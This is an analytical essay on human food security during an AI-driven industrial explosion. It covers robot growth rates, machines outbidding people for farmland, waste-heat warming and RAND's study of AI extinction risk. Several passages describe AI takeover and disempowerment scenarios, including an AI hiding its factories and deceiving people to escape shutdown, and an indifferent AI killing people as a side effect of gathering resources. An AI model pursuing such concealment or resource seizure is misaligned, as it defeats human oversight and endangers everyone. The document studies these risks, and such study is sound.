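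Suppose robots became able to do most manual jobs. Denain and Rivière conclude from wartime booms in tanks, aircraft and drones that a comparable surge in demand could cut the doubling time for well-established types of robot to 10 to 16 months. New factories would take 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Humanoids also need precise gearboxes for their joints, and current supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Even so, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year three years after the surge began. These estimates assume that people run the factories, and mostly leave out robots building more robots.

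That possibility is central to the estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) of how fast an economy that needs no human workers could grow. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, starts from official tables that show what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017. He then calculates how fast these industries as a whole could double if robots did all the work and the economy used its output to build more machines. He finds that they could double in about a year, or in somewhat under two years once construction delays are included.

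If a group of factories needs 17 months to produce a second group like itself, and each new machine starts work as soon as it is finished, growth compounds like interest and output doubles in about 12 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have no one to staff them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An automated economy could make its own workers, and in Binder's model it would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half its output.

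The first few years would be slower, because today's factories make few of the machines that an automated economy needs. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. Natural resources would not stop the growth, since mining is only about 1 per cent of output. But an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. He thinks growth could be faster than he estimates, because an automated economy would not keep using methods designed around human workers.

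Others consider much faster growth possible. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week. The last stage they describe relies on building products atom by atom, which nobody can yet do on an industrial scale. Doubling every year doesn't require that invention, but it still requires robots that can do every job in mining, construction and manufacturing.

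### Comparing industrial growth with the food schedules

The table shows how much an economy would grow while people were getting new food ready. It assumes steady growth, so it overstates how much the economy would grow in the slow early years.

| Time available | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year: seaweed and greenhouses | 4 times larger | 2 times | 1.15 times |
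| 22 months: US food stocks in September | 13 times | 3.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 3.5 years: gas-fed protein for the world | 128 times | 11 times | 1.6 times |

If the economy doubled every five years, people could have every food in the table ready before it had doubled once. If it doubled every year, they could start seaweed and greenhouse production while conditions were still fairly familiar, but there would be eleven times as much industry by the time gas-fed protein was ready. If it doubled every six months, even seaweed farmers would face four times as much industry competing for the coast by their first large harvest.

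An industrial expansion might take farmland gradually, which would give people more warning than a nuclear war. If people ate the crops that now go to animals and fuel, wasted nothing and shared the food, they could lose around 60 per cent of the harvest and still have 2,100 kilocalories each a day. If machines occupied 1 per cent of cropland and doubled their share every year, they would reach 60 per cent in nearly six years and occupy the rest about nine months later.

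People who waited for hunger before acting would therefore be too late. To have 3.5 years to build gas-fed protein plants, they would have to start when machines held only about 5 per cent of cropland and food was still plentiful. Governments might not spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a shortage that had not begun. If the land held by machines doubled every five years instead, people could wait to start building until machines held more than a third of it.

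The builders would also face high prices. Binder expects investors in the first years of automation to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Food plants need a lot of both, and chillers, the equipment in shortest supply, can also cool computers. Synonym's schedule could therefore lengthen when people most needed the plants built quickly.

### Could the machines build the food plants?

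An automated economy could build food plants much faster than people can. After four doublings of construction capacity, the $6.1 trillion programme to supply all the world's calories would take only about 3 per cent of a year's construction. Energy would also be less of a constraint, because on Binder's schedule electricity generation would be four times today's level after six years, more than enough to feed everyone on hydrogen-fed bacteria.

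This reply assumes that someone tells the machines to make food. Binder points out that the same machines could build homes and hospitals or weapons, and that nothing about the machines determines which. If people were in charge, they could direct a small part of the output to food and probably prevent a famine. But then the economy would not be indifferent to them, and the argument for side-effect extinction would not apply. If indifferent AIs were in charge, greater capacity would not help people unless they could buy some of the output or the AIs had another reason to produce food.

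People might own land, mines or shares in the machines, which they could trade for food factories as long as the AIs respected human property. Even human owners might be slow to set capacity aside for food, because countries and companies that reinvested more would outgrow the rest. Forethought lists this competition among the topics of an interview with Binder, as a reason agreements to grow slowly would be unstable.

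People would do best to build the plants while they still controlled the factories that made the equipment. A plant finished then could keep feeding people after they lost that control, but only if they could still get gas, electricity, fertiliser and spare parts.

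## What could people eat if industry stopped serving them?

People could lose gas, electricity, fertiliser and spare parts because industry had broken down, or because it was booming but serving an AI economy instead. Researchers have studied the breakdown in some detail, as the industry-loss scenario. It would leave people short of fertiliser. If industry served an AI economy, people might be just as short of fertiliser and would also have to compete for land, which they wouldn't after a breakdown.

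### How much would farms grow without industry?

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated crop yields after a worldwide loss of electricity. They divided farmland into cells about 9 kilometres across and fitted a formula that relates each cell's yield to its nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil. The formula multiplies these effects, so if losing irrigation cut a yield by 40 per cent and losing machinery cut it by 30 per cent, losing both would leave 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 per cent, of the original yield.

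There is enough diesel above ground to run farm machinery for about a year, and leftover nitrogen fertiliser would cover about 12 per cent of normal use. First-year yield losses would range from 15 per cent for soybeans to 37 per cent for wheat. Once the diesel and fertiliser ran out, the losses would be 48 per cent for maize and wheat, 42 per cent for soybeans and 35 per cent for rice. García Martínez and colleagues give the first-year loss for wheat, 37 per cent, but later-year losses for the other crops.

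ALLFED says that a total collapse of industrial output could reduce staple food production by up to 48 per cent. That is the loss per hectare for the two worst-affected crops, and the calorie-weighted loss for all four crops is nearer 45 per cent. "Up to" is misleading, because the true loss could easily be larger. The formula leaves out farmers' skills and seed supply. Most maize grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy every year, and seed saved from those plants may do badly. The 48 per cent would also apply to total production only if farmers planted as much land as before.

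The formula is also based on comparisons between places that differ in many ways, so it may reflect correlation rather than cause. It implies that rice yields would rise by more than 10 per cent without pesticides, which is hard to believe.

*Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, by Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, uses historical yields to estimate how far crop yields would fall without industry. Japanese rice yields in 1870 were about 40 per cent below the world average in 2000, and American wheat yields in 1860 were about 70 per cent below it. The paper assumes a 60 per cent loss and calculates that the harvest could still meet 115 per cent of human needs if people halved their food waste and stopped using edible crops for animal feed and biofuel.

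The two studies disagree most about Europe. Cole and colleagues put European yields at seven times the preindustrial level, which implies a loss of about 86 per cent. Moersdorf and colleagues find an average loss of 44 per cent there, with losses of up to 75 per cent in parts of Central Europe.

Under the pessimistic estimates, Europe would produce 1,300 kilocalories per person per day and Africa 1,800, while North America would produce 5,500. Cole and colleagues propose moving 440 million people overseas in wind-powered ships, mostly to North America, and bringing grain back on the return journeys. They find this technically feasible but don't consider politics or economics. They also estimate that Africa has less than two months of stored food. Jehn and colleagues find that most countries would lose 25 to 50 per cent of their food imports because of lower yields, without counting disabled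 ports and ships.

### How would people farm by hand?

People would have to kill most of their livestock but keep cattle to pull ploughs. One animal can work about 7.4 hectares, and the world has one for every 1.2 hectares of cultivated land, which is easily enough. But modern cattle are not bred or trained for the work, and farmers would need to make ploughs and harnesses.

Fertiliser would be harder to replace. Moersdorf and colleagues assume one working animal for every five hectares, and each produces about 40 kilograms of nitrogen a year in manure. That comes to 8 kilograms per hectare, compared with an average of about 74 kilograms of synthetic nitrogen today. Human waste could add more. Humanity excretes about a third as much nitrogen as farmers now apply in fertiliser, based on Richards's figure of 4.55 kilograms per person a year, though some would escape into air and water. Beans,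 peas and other legumes have bacteria in their roots that take nitrogen from the air, so farmers could plant them beside cereals. Wood ash supplies potassium but little phosphorus.

Farmers could also clear forest without chainsaws by removing a ring of bark from each tree, which kills it, and burning the tree once it has dried. Cole and colleagues calculate that farming all the world's forest land as well would raise production to 380 per cent of human needs, but they treat this as a last resort because of the smoke, the carbon dioxide and the loss of species. At preindustrial yields, a plant-based diet takes about 2,000 square metres per person, allowing for waste, so a village of a hundred people would need only 20 hectares.

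People could get protein from leaves by grinding and pressing them, heating or acidifying the juice until the protein clumps, then straining out the clumps and drying them. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that crop residues in Nigeria could feed between 3.9 and 18.1 million people this way, up to five times as many as feeding the residues to cattle would. They consider this estimate an upper bound. The work is slow, the product tastes bitter and grassy, and some leaves are toxic. Traditional local plants, including wild tropical ones, might also help people who know how to prepare them, but nobody has worked out how many people they could feed.

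The world now grows 5,500 kilocalories of crops per person per day, which gives a rough range for how many people could live by these methods. If yields fell by 45 per cent and a quarter of the food went to waste, the rest could feed all 8.3 billion people. If yields fell by 60 per cent, with the same waste, it could feed about 6.5 billion. If farmers also planted only half of today's cropland, because they lacked seed, tools and trained animals, it could feed about 3.3 billion. Many more would probably die in the first year, in cities without water or transport, before they could reach a farm.

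### What could isolated groups make?

Richards considers a harsher case, in which society collapses after every crop has died. Small groups would start by eating stored grain. The United States has about 8,000 grain stores away from farms, and even in September the average one could feed 1,000 people for over 20 years. The stores would last that long only if most of the population died before eating them. Grain can also spoil in under a year in poor conditions, though it keeps for more than ten years in good ones, which people have sometimes achieved by burying it.

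In theory, some industrial sites could support large groups. The 31 biggest American gas wells each produce enough gas to grow bacteria that could feed about a million people. But important parts of a power station typically last two to five years, and replacements take 8 to 18 months to obtain even with industry running. A standby generator running constantly would wear out in about one to three years.

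Solar panels last 25 to 30 years, and the inverters that connect them to ordinary equipment last 10 to 15. The average American solar microgrid, a small network that can run independently, could power the production of bacterial food for about 2,800 people. Those people would still need gas and traces of metals such as cobalt, which the United States mines at only two sites.

Simpler methods also need surprising amounts of material, space or time. Fungi can grow on peat treated with acid and heat, in a tank of about one cubic metre per person. The recipe that Richards examines takes over 800 kilograms of fertiliser salts and acid to feed one person for a year, nearly four times the weight of the food, unless people reuse the liquid. Duckweed could feed someone from 100 square metres of nutrient-rich pond, but ordinary American fresh water contains so little nitrogen that 1,000 to 10,000 square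 metres would be more realistic. Termites eat wood, but one person would need more than a hundred mature colonies, which take about five years to mature.

Growing oyster mushrooms on logs takes only hand tools, some starter fungus and 5 to 10 tonnes of wood per person a year. Crops often fail. In one study of shiitake, another edible mushroom, 6 of 20 trials produced nothing. Mushrooms are most worth growing when sunlight and industry fail together, a combination that *Feeding Everyone if the Sun is Obscured* considers. With normal sunlight, the same labour would produce far more food in a field.

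Richards compares people living by these methods to hunter-gatherers, whose groups seem to have died out often. Before farming, the whole world probably had only a few million people. That is a reasonable guess at how many people foraging and fishing could support on a healthy planet, and about a thousandth of the number that hand farming might support. Access to farmland therefore matters more to survivors than any of these unusual foods.

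### How could machines outbid people for food?

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how people could lose that land without a war. It sorts the ways AI could kill all or almost all humans by who intends the killing: states, institutions, individuals, AIs or nobody.

In the scenario where nobody intends people to die, companies hand their correspondence to language models, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. Many people come to see robots as friends, and some countries give them legal rights. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons, and they soon do most of the world's producing and consuming. People become a minority of customers and voters. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels and other infrastructure becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that is harmless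 to machines also spreads. Most of the remaining people die within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture.

The dates look early, since manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them. Critch and Tsimerman give no prices, so the figures here are a rough estimate. In a sunny place, a hectare of solar farm generates about 850,000 kilowatt-hours a year, worth $42,500 at 5 cents each. A hectare of wheat feeds 18 people, who would each have to pay about $2,400 a year for the wheat to earn as much. That is more than billions of people now live on.

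Farmers still grow wheat because building a solar farm uses up most of the income it earns, and because demand for electricity is limited. Solar farms could generate all the world's present electricity on about 38 million hectares, an area equal to just over 2 per cent of cropland. An AI economy could remove both obstacles. Robots could make panels very cheaply, and if electricity use doubled about five and a half times, the panels would cover an area equal to all of today's cropland. Deserts would be an obvious place to start, but farmland is often flatter and closer to roads and water.

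Wages might fall below the price of food. The land that feeds one person on wheat could supply about 5 kilowatts of electricity around the clock. If a robot could do a person's job on half a kilowatt, that land could power ten robots, and competition could push the person's wage that low. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, people can gain from trading even with someone who is better at everything, but the gain may be too small to live on.

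In his 1981 book *Poverty and Famines*, the economist Amartya Sen argued that famine can occur even when there is enough food, because some people cannot obtain it. He used the term "entitlement" for the food a person can legally obtain by growing it, buying it, working for it or receiving it from others. If the price of rice doubles and wages stay the same, a labourer can starve near a full granary without anyone breaking the law. ALLFED likewise notes that famines often happen because the people who most need food cannot get it, for financial or political reasons.

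In the solar scenario, people first lose the ability to pay for food, and then the food supply shrinks. High food prices normally encourage farmers to plant more. An expert in Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* says that "farm households respond to economic incentives". But if a solar company offers a farmer more than any hungry customer can, the same incentive leads the farmer to stop growing food.

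### Could ownership, taxes or law keep people fed?

An economist could object that if people own the land the solar company rents, its rising value makes them richer. They could also switch to a food that uses less land, such as hydrogen-fed bacteria. Growing enough to feed one person takes about 8,800 kilowatt-hours a year, or $440 worth of electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus the cost of the factory. If automated construction made solar panels nearly free, someone who leased out one hectare could buy enough electricity to feed almost a hundred people. The danger is greatest for those who own neither land nor shares, including tenants, labourers and many city dwellers.

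Governments could pay to feed everyone on bacteria. The electricity would cost about $3.6 trillion a year, roughly 3 per cent of the world's present economic output, and a smaller share as the economy grew. Governments could also ban solar farms on enough cropland to feed everyone, which is about 5 per cent of all land at today's yields, or about two and a half times as much without industrial inputs.

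These remedies work only if governments keep acting for people. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that governments might gradually stop doing so, a process they call gradual disempowerment. Critch and Tsimerman summarise it as humanity slowly losing control of large systems it depends on, such as politics, the economy and culture. Companies now need human workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to look after people. If AIs filled all these roles, that reason would weaken, even if no AI ever seized power.

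Governments support many people who neither work nor fight, such as pensioners, but pensioners vote, and so do their working relatives. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, robots outnumber human voters, so appeals to preserve humanity have little political force. Much therefore depends on whether people give machines property and votes, which they would decide while they still had most of both.

The scenario explains mass death better than it explains extinction. Most of the remaining people starve or die of other side effects, but people farming by hand could survive on land too steep, cloudy or remote for solar panels, as long as pollution did not reach them. Critch and Tsimerman's definition of omnicide, however, includes the death of almost everyone. The machines also deliberately kill people who protest violently.

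### Which foods would people have to compete for?

*Resilient foods* (2024), by ALLFED's Florian Jehn, sorts foods by whether they need sunlight, working infrastructure or neither. This classification is useful for planning for a nuclear war or a power failure, but it does not cover an economy that leaves the infrastructure intact and uses it for something other than feeding people. ALLFED says high-tech foods have great potential if the grid is undamaged, factories are standing and people can go to work. In an AI economy, the grid and the factories could be intact, and people might still be unable to afford what they produce.

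| Food | Main needs | If industry broke down | What an AI economy would also want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas-fed bacteria | Gas, grid, steel tanks, fertiliser | Production stops almost everywhere | Gas, electricity, steel |
| Hydrogen-fed bacteria | Grid, electrolysers, steel tanks, fertiliser | Production stops almost everywhere | Electricity, steel, equipment |
| Wood sugar | Mills, power, acid, forest | Production mostly stops | Power, chemicals, forest land |
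| Greenhouse crops | Plastic film, open land | Continue until the film wears out | Land, sunlight, plastic |
| Relocated crops | Seed, fertiliser, fuel, open land | Continue with much lower yields | Land, fuel, chemical plants |
| Seaweed | Rope, small boats, clean coast; ports for trade | Continues near the coast | Coast, cooling water |
| Fish | Boats, clean sea; fuel and ports for large catches | Small boats continue | Ports, fuel, cooling water |
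| Hand-farmed crops and leaf protein | Open land, hand tools, animals | Continue | Land |
| Log mushrooms | Forest, hand tools, starter fungus | Continue | Forest land |

People farming with hand tools would not have to compete with an AI economy for steel and gas, but they would still compete with it for land. Foods can be compared by how much electricity the AI economy would forgo to feed one person for a year. For gas-fed bacteria, the figure is about 2,800 kilowatt-hours, counting both the electricity the factory uses and what a power station could have generated from the gas. For hydrogen-fed bacteria, it is 8,800. Wheat takes up land that could hold solar panels, so its figure is 47,000 at today's yields and about 117,000 at preindustrial yields. On land the machines could use, preindustrial wheat, the food that would best survive a breakdown, would therefore require the AI economy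 to forgo about 40 times as much electricity as gas-fed bacteria, the food that depends most on industry. On land where solar panels and anything else the machines might build would be useless, the AI economy would lose almost nothing by letting people grow wheat this way.

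## Does planning for a single shock carry over to disruption that keeps growing?

Plans for a nuclear winter assume that the climate gets worse for a few years and then recovers. A growing AI economy could keep changing the climate, which would affect even people growing wheat on land that machines don't use.

### How a nuclear winter begins and ends

Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, simulated 150 million tonnes of soot entering the upper atmosphere during one week in May. Sunlight heats the soot, which warms the surrounding air and rises with it as high as 80 kilometres, far above any rain that could wash it out. The soot spreads across most of the northern hemisphere within a week and reaches the southern hemisphere a week later.

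| Time since the war | Sunlight at the surface | Average global temperature |
|---|---|---|
| First 6 months | 30–40% of normal | Falling quickly |
| 1 year | Under 40% | 9.5 °C below normal |
| 2 years | Under 40% | Near its lowest |
| 3 years | Rises above 40% | Still very low |
| About 6 years | Still reduced | 6 °C below normal |
| 10 years | Normal | Slightly below normal |
| Up to 15 years | Normal | 0.5–1 °C below normal |

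The ocean stores so much heat that the planet keeps cooling for about a year after the loss of sunlight peaks. The sky clears because soot particles stick together, grow and fall faster. On average, half the remaining soot disappears about every two and a half years, and less than 2 million tonnes are left after a decade. In an older model, where the particles stayed small, 19 million tonnes remained at that point, so the recovery could be slower.

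Food plans depend on this recovery. If harvests never recovered, the stored food in Rivers and colleagues' model would have to last for more and more months, and each month's share would shrink to almost nothing.

Stored food also runs out much sooner if a shortage keeps growing. Suppose the world has stored enough to feed everyone for six months. If harvests fall short by a steady 10 per cent, the stores can cover the gap for five years. If the shortfall starts at 10 per cent and doubles every year, they run out after two and a half years. Storing ten times as much food would cover the steady shortfall for 50 years, but the growing one for only seven and a half.

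### How much would waste heat warm the planet?

Human energy use now releases about 20 terawatts of heat. Spread over the Earth's surface of about 510 trillion square metres, this comes to 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air (Balbi and Lingam, 2024, *Waste Heat and Habitability*). Waste heat is therefore a trivial cause of global warming today, but eight doublings of energy use would multiply it by 256, to about 10 watts per square metre.

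Climate scientists measure how strongly the planet responds to extra heat by the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. The explainer *Climate sensitivity* gives this as about 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, based on the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). *Calculating ECS from The Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) uses a figure of about 3.93 watts per square metre for the extra heat that a doubling traps. Each extra watt per square metre would therefore warm the planet by about 0.76 °C in the long run, and 10 watts would warm it by about 7.6 °C, with a likely range of 6.4 to 10.2 °C.

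This assumes that a watt of waste heat has the same effect as a watt trapped by carbon dioxide. The fourth-power law alone gives only 3 °C for the same heat, because it leaves out climate feedbacks. Balbi and Lingam use a formula of that kind and acknowledge that it probably underestimates the warming. When they checked it against climate simulations of waste heat in the United States and western Europe in 2100, the formula gave 0.36 °C of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

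| Doublings from today | Energy use, terawatts | Heat, watts per square metre | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.03 °C |
| 6 | 1,280 | 2.5 | 1.9 °C |
| 7 | 2,560 | 5 | 3.8 °C |
| 8 | 5,120 | 10 | 7.7 °C |
| 9 | 10,240 | 20 | 15 °C |
| 10 | 20,480 | 40 | 31 °C |

Each doubling adds as much heat as all earlier growth in energy use combined. The first seven doublings would leave most of the world habitable, and two more would confine people mainly to high plateaus and the polar regions. The 31 °C figure is a rough extrapolation, because nobody knows whether the climate would still respond in proportion to the added heat. Balbi and Lingam estimate that the Earth could start losing its oceans to space at about 42 °C of warming, give or take 10 °C.

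Making machines more efficient would only delay this. If they released a tenth as much heat for the same work, they would cause the same warming a little over three doublings later. The speed of growth matters more than efficiency. Human energy use has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1800. At that rate eight doublings would take 280 years, compared with eight years for an economy that doubled every year.

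### What the ocean would delay

The IPCC also estimates how much the planet would warm by the time carbon dioxide doubled, if the doubling took 70 years. Its best estimate is 1.8 °C, which implies 4.6 °C for 10 watts per square metre. IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more* reports a new study that raises the estimate to 2.25 °C, which implies 5.7 °C, though one of the researchers says the result needs more evidence.

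If the economy doubled every year, the ocean would have much less time to warm than in those 70-year experiments. Waste heat would reach 10 watts per square metre after eight years. A rough calculation that spreads the heat through the top 70 metres of the sea gives just under 2 °C of warming by then. The warming would then double every year along with the heat, so it would pass 7.7 °C a little over two years later. The ocean would delay the danger by about two doublings. Land would warm faster than the average because it stores less heat than the sea.

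The delay would also make the early warming easy to miss. After six doublings in six years, waste heat would have warmed the planet by only about 0.4 °C, but four years later the warming would be about 7 °C. People would get much more warning from energy statistics than from temperature readings.

### Would solar power avoid the problem?

Solar power adds less heat than fusion or fission because its only new heat comes from sunlight that would otherwise have been reflected into space. Balbi and Lingam consider an ideal case in which the Earth reflects 30 per cent of sunlight and perfectly black panels convert all the light they absorb into power. Each watt of power then adds 0.3 watts of heat.

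Real panels convert only about a fifth of the light, so they must catch five watts of sunlight to produce one watt of electricity. If the Earth would have reflected 30 per cent of that light, the panels would add 1.5 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. A typical nuclear power station adds about three, including the heat from using the electricity, and a fusion plant that drove steam turbines might add about the same. Panels on dark ground or floating on the sea would add less than 1.5 watts, because those surfaces reflect little light.

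An economy that ran on solar power would soon run short of land. Even if panels covered sunny places edge to edge, eight doublings of today's energy use would take nearly all the land outside Antarctica. People would probably lose their fields and sunlight before heat made most of the planet uninhabitable. Some of the foods designed for a nuclear winter would help, but people would have to live on them permanently.

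### What if the refuge changes too?

After a nuclear war, farmers would move cool-weather crops towards the equator and could move them back when the sky cleared. If machines kept heating the planet, farmers would have to move towards the poles, then move again as it got hotter.

In the middle latitudes, the average temperature falls by very roughly 1 °C for every 150 kilometres towards the pole. If global warming rose from 2 to 4 °C, a farmer would have to move about 300 kilometres poleward to keep the same climate. The next doubling, to 8 °C, would mean moving another 600 kilometres, and the one after that, to 16 °C, another 1,200. High latitudes usually warm faster than the rest of the planet, so the distances would be longer than these. Near the poles, farmers would also face thin soils and winters with almost no daylight.

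Relocating crops takes about ten months to improve the harvest. If warming doubled every year, the climate farmers had chosen their seed for would be almost gone by then. They could plant for the next year's climate instead, but they would need good forecasts and enough suitable seed. Wild food might disappear as well. Balbi and Lingam cite a modelling study in which rapid warming of about 6 °C is enough to cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. This could deprive migrants of game, edible plants and the insects that pollinate crops.

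Moving uphill has the same weakness. If a coastal town became unlivable at 12 °C of warming, a plateau at 3,000 metres, where peak wet-bulb temperatures are about 10 °C lower, would stay livable until about 25 °C. That is a large difference in climate, but it is only slightly more than one doubling of the warming, so moving would gain the townspeople about a year if the economy doubled every year, and a little over five years if it doubled every five.

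To gain the same amount of time again, their next refuge would have to stay habitable through about 50 °C of warming, and nowhere on the surface would. This is the main reason to doubt that the human record of migration and adaptation would carry over to disruption that keeps growing. In the past, people who reached a better place could usually stay long enough to learn how to live there.

### RAND's case that people would survive

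RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon started from the opposite expectation in their 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Their hypothesis, which Vermeer gives in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". They tried to disprove it by asking whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate, leaving aside whether it would want to. They did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction.

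The world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads could not hit everyone or contaminate all farmland, and their fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Disease was harder to rule out as a cause of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to restore the species. But an attacker might combine several pathogens and then hunt down the communities that had isolated themselves.

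The team also concluded that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction even if AI accelerated it, because people could move to new places, including the poles. Their geoengineering scenario uses much stronger greenhouse gases, which factories can make in bulk and which stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would leave people nowhere to live. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report calls this a true extinction threat that could falsify the hypothesis, but says it is unclear how AI would play a key part in it.

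Vermeer's estimate of how much greenhouse gas would threaten everyone looks too low. Sulphur hexafluoride, an insulating gas used in electrical equipment, is one of the strongest greenhouse gases known. Releasing 300 million tonnes would add 6 or 7 watts of heating per square metre and eventually warm the planet by about 5 °C. People could survive that in many places. Several times as much might threaten everyone, and an automated chemical industry could make it. The gas lasts so long that the effect of even a single release would be close to permanent. Waiting for the air to clear, as it does after a nuclear war, would therefore fail.

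### Could it happen by accident?

Vermeer says that none of RAND's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the means to keep running without humans. If he is right, and the same is true of every other way of destroying humanity, then an AI could not cause extinction as a side effect.

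His conclusion is plausible for the greenhouse gases. Industry now leaks roughly 9,000 tonnes of sulphur hexafluoride a year. At that rate, reaching 300 million tonnes would take more than 30,000 years. Even if the leaks doubled every year, it would take about 14 years, and waste heat from an economy running on fusion would have overheated the planet well before then.

But waste heat is not one of the three threats that RAND examined. An economy produces it by running machines, whatever the machines are for, so no one has to intend it. RAND's requirement that the AIs hide their factories also makes sense only while people can still shut them down.

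RAND's case also depends on people having time to respond. Making enough gas to overheat the planet is a large industrial project, and an AI would have to hide it until it was too late to stop. An industrial expansion would be even harder to hide. *The industrial explosion* describes an early stage in which AIs direct human workers, before robots take over most physical jobs. During that stage, people could refuse to build power stations, or governments could limit how many are built. Acting then would be much more effective than any food programme, because it would stop the damage from growing.

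The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning non-profit, objects that people could lose control long before many of them died. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, points out that the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people. Once an AI was in control, it could take as long as it liked to kill everyone else. The Observatory also objects that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. That is a fair criticism of a study that aims to rule out extinction, although the reply does not identify a fourth method that would work.

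RAND is less confident about survivors than its hypothesis suggests. The Sociable quotes its warning that a viable population could still face a high risk of extinction, because it would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. If disruption keeps growing, that catastrophe might come by the time the disruption has doubled once more.

### What if growth stops or moves into space?

Exponential growth on one planet has to end, and people could survive if it ended early enough. Balbi and Lingam describe two ways for a technological civilisation to avoid making its planet uninhabitable. It can stop increasing its energy use, or produce and release the energy elsewhere, in space or on lifeless worlds.

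If growth stopped after seven doublings, waste heat would eventually warm the Earth by about 3.8 °C. People would suffer badly, but farmers could move to a new climate and expect it to settle. Most of the methods designed for a nuclear winter would then be useful again, with heat-tolerant crops in place of cold-tolerant ones. If growth stopped two doublings later, the eventual warming would be about 15 °C. The ocean would spread this warming over decades, so people would have more time to reach the remaining refuges than if growth had continued.

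Moving new industry into space would have the same effect as stopping growth on Earth. When the industry moved would again matter more than where it went. If the economy doubled every year, moving two years late would leave industry on Earth producing four times as much heat as moving on time.

An AI would have some reason of its own to limit the heat, since computers and power stations are harder to cool on a hot planet. But many computer chips can run at 60 or 70 °C, so a limit low enough for the hardware could still be far too high for people.

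Balbi and Lingam also mention reflecting some sunlight away, with particles in the air or screens in space. Blocking about 4 per cent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs would offset the heat from eight doublings and hardly harm crops. Ten doublings would require blocking 17 per cent. Twelve would require 67 per cent, which would leave farms about as dark as in the early years of a nuclear winter. If someone built them, screens could therefore give people two or three more doublings with little loss of food.

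### Foods that don't need the climate to recover

Some of the foods in the nuclear winter plans, such as bacteria grown on natural gas or hydrogen, would work just as well if the disruption never ended. Rivers and colleagues use them to help fill a gap of several years, but a country with enough gas could in principle keep producing them for centuries.

People could also escape much of the heat for a long time by living underground. Heat takes about a year to travel 5 or 6 metres through rock and about a century to travel 50 or 60, because going ten times as deep takes a hundred times as long. A deep shelter would therefore stay near its original temperature for decades after the surface became deadly, provided people pumped out the heat that they and their equipment produced. An ideal air conditioner keeping a room at 25 °C needs about twice as much electricity when the air outside is at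 69 °C as when it is at 45 °C, so cooling would get harder but not suddenly become impossible.

The inhabitants would probably run out of spare parts before the cooling failed. Generators, pumps and tanks wear out whether or not the climate is changing. But a community that stored three times as many durable parts could last about three times as long, while finding a refuge that could withstand three times as much warming would gain it only the time warming takes to double about one and a half times. For people preparing for disruption that keeps growing, stores of parts and the ability to make new ones are therefore more valuable than stores of food or land in a cooler place.

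## Would an indifferent AI leave adapted survivors alone?

A community with a deep shelter and plenty of spare parts might survive the heat, as long as the AIs did not want its land or see its members as a danger. Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether AIs would leave such people alone, mostly in essays and comments on the forum LessWrong. Both sides think an AI takeover would be a disaster, but they disagree about whether AIs would spare people if doing so took almost no resources.

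### Why Soares expects an indifferent AI to kill everyone

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI would kill people as a side effect of gathering resources. He assumes that it gives human life no weight and has a use for more resources. Living things contain energy, and such an AI would collect it as long as this yielded more energy than it used, even if the Sun offered far more. He recalls that burning the living things on a square metre releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. That is roughly right for land, where plants hold about 100 megajoules per square metre, or six days of sunlight.

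The same test has a different result for scattered people. A human body contains roughly 150 kilowatt-hours of chemical energy, mostly in fat. A square metre of solar farm produces that much in less than two years. Machines searching a mountain range for a few hundred survivors could easily use more energy than they would get from the bodies. An AI that followed Soares's rule might therefore ignore the people themselves, but it could still burn the forests and grassland they lived on.

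Soares adds that an AI could kill everyone by enclosing the Sun. He expects the Earth would then freeze. Infrared from the shell could instead keep it warm or even overheat it, but crops would die without sunlight either way.

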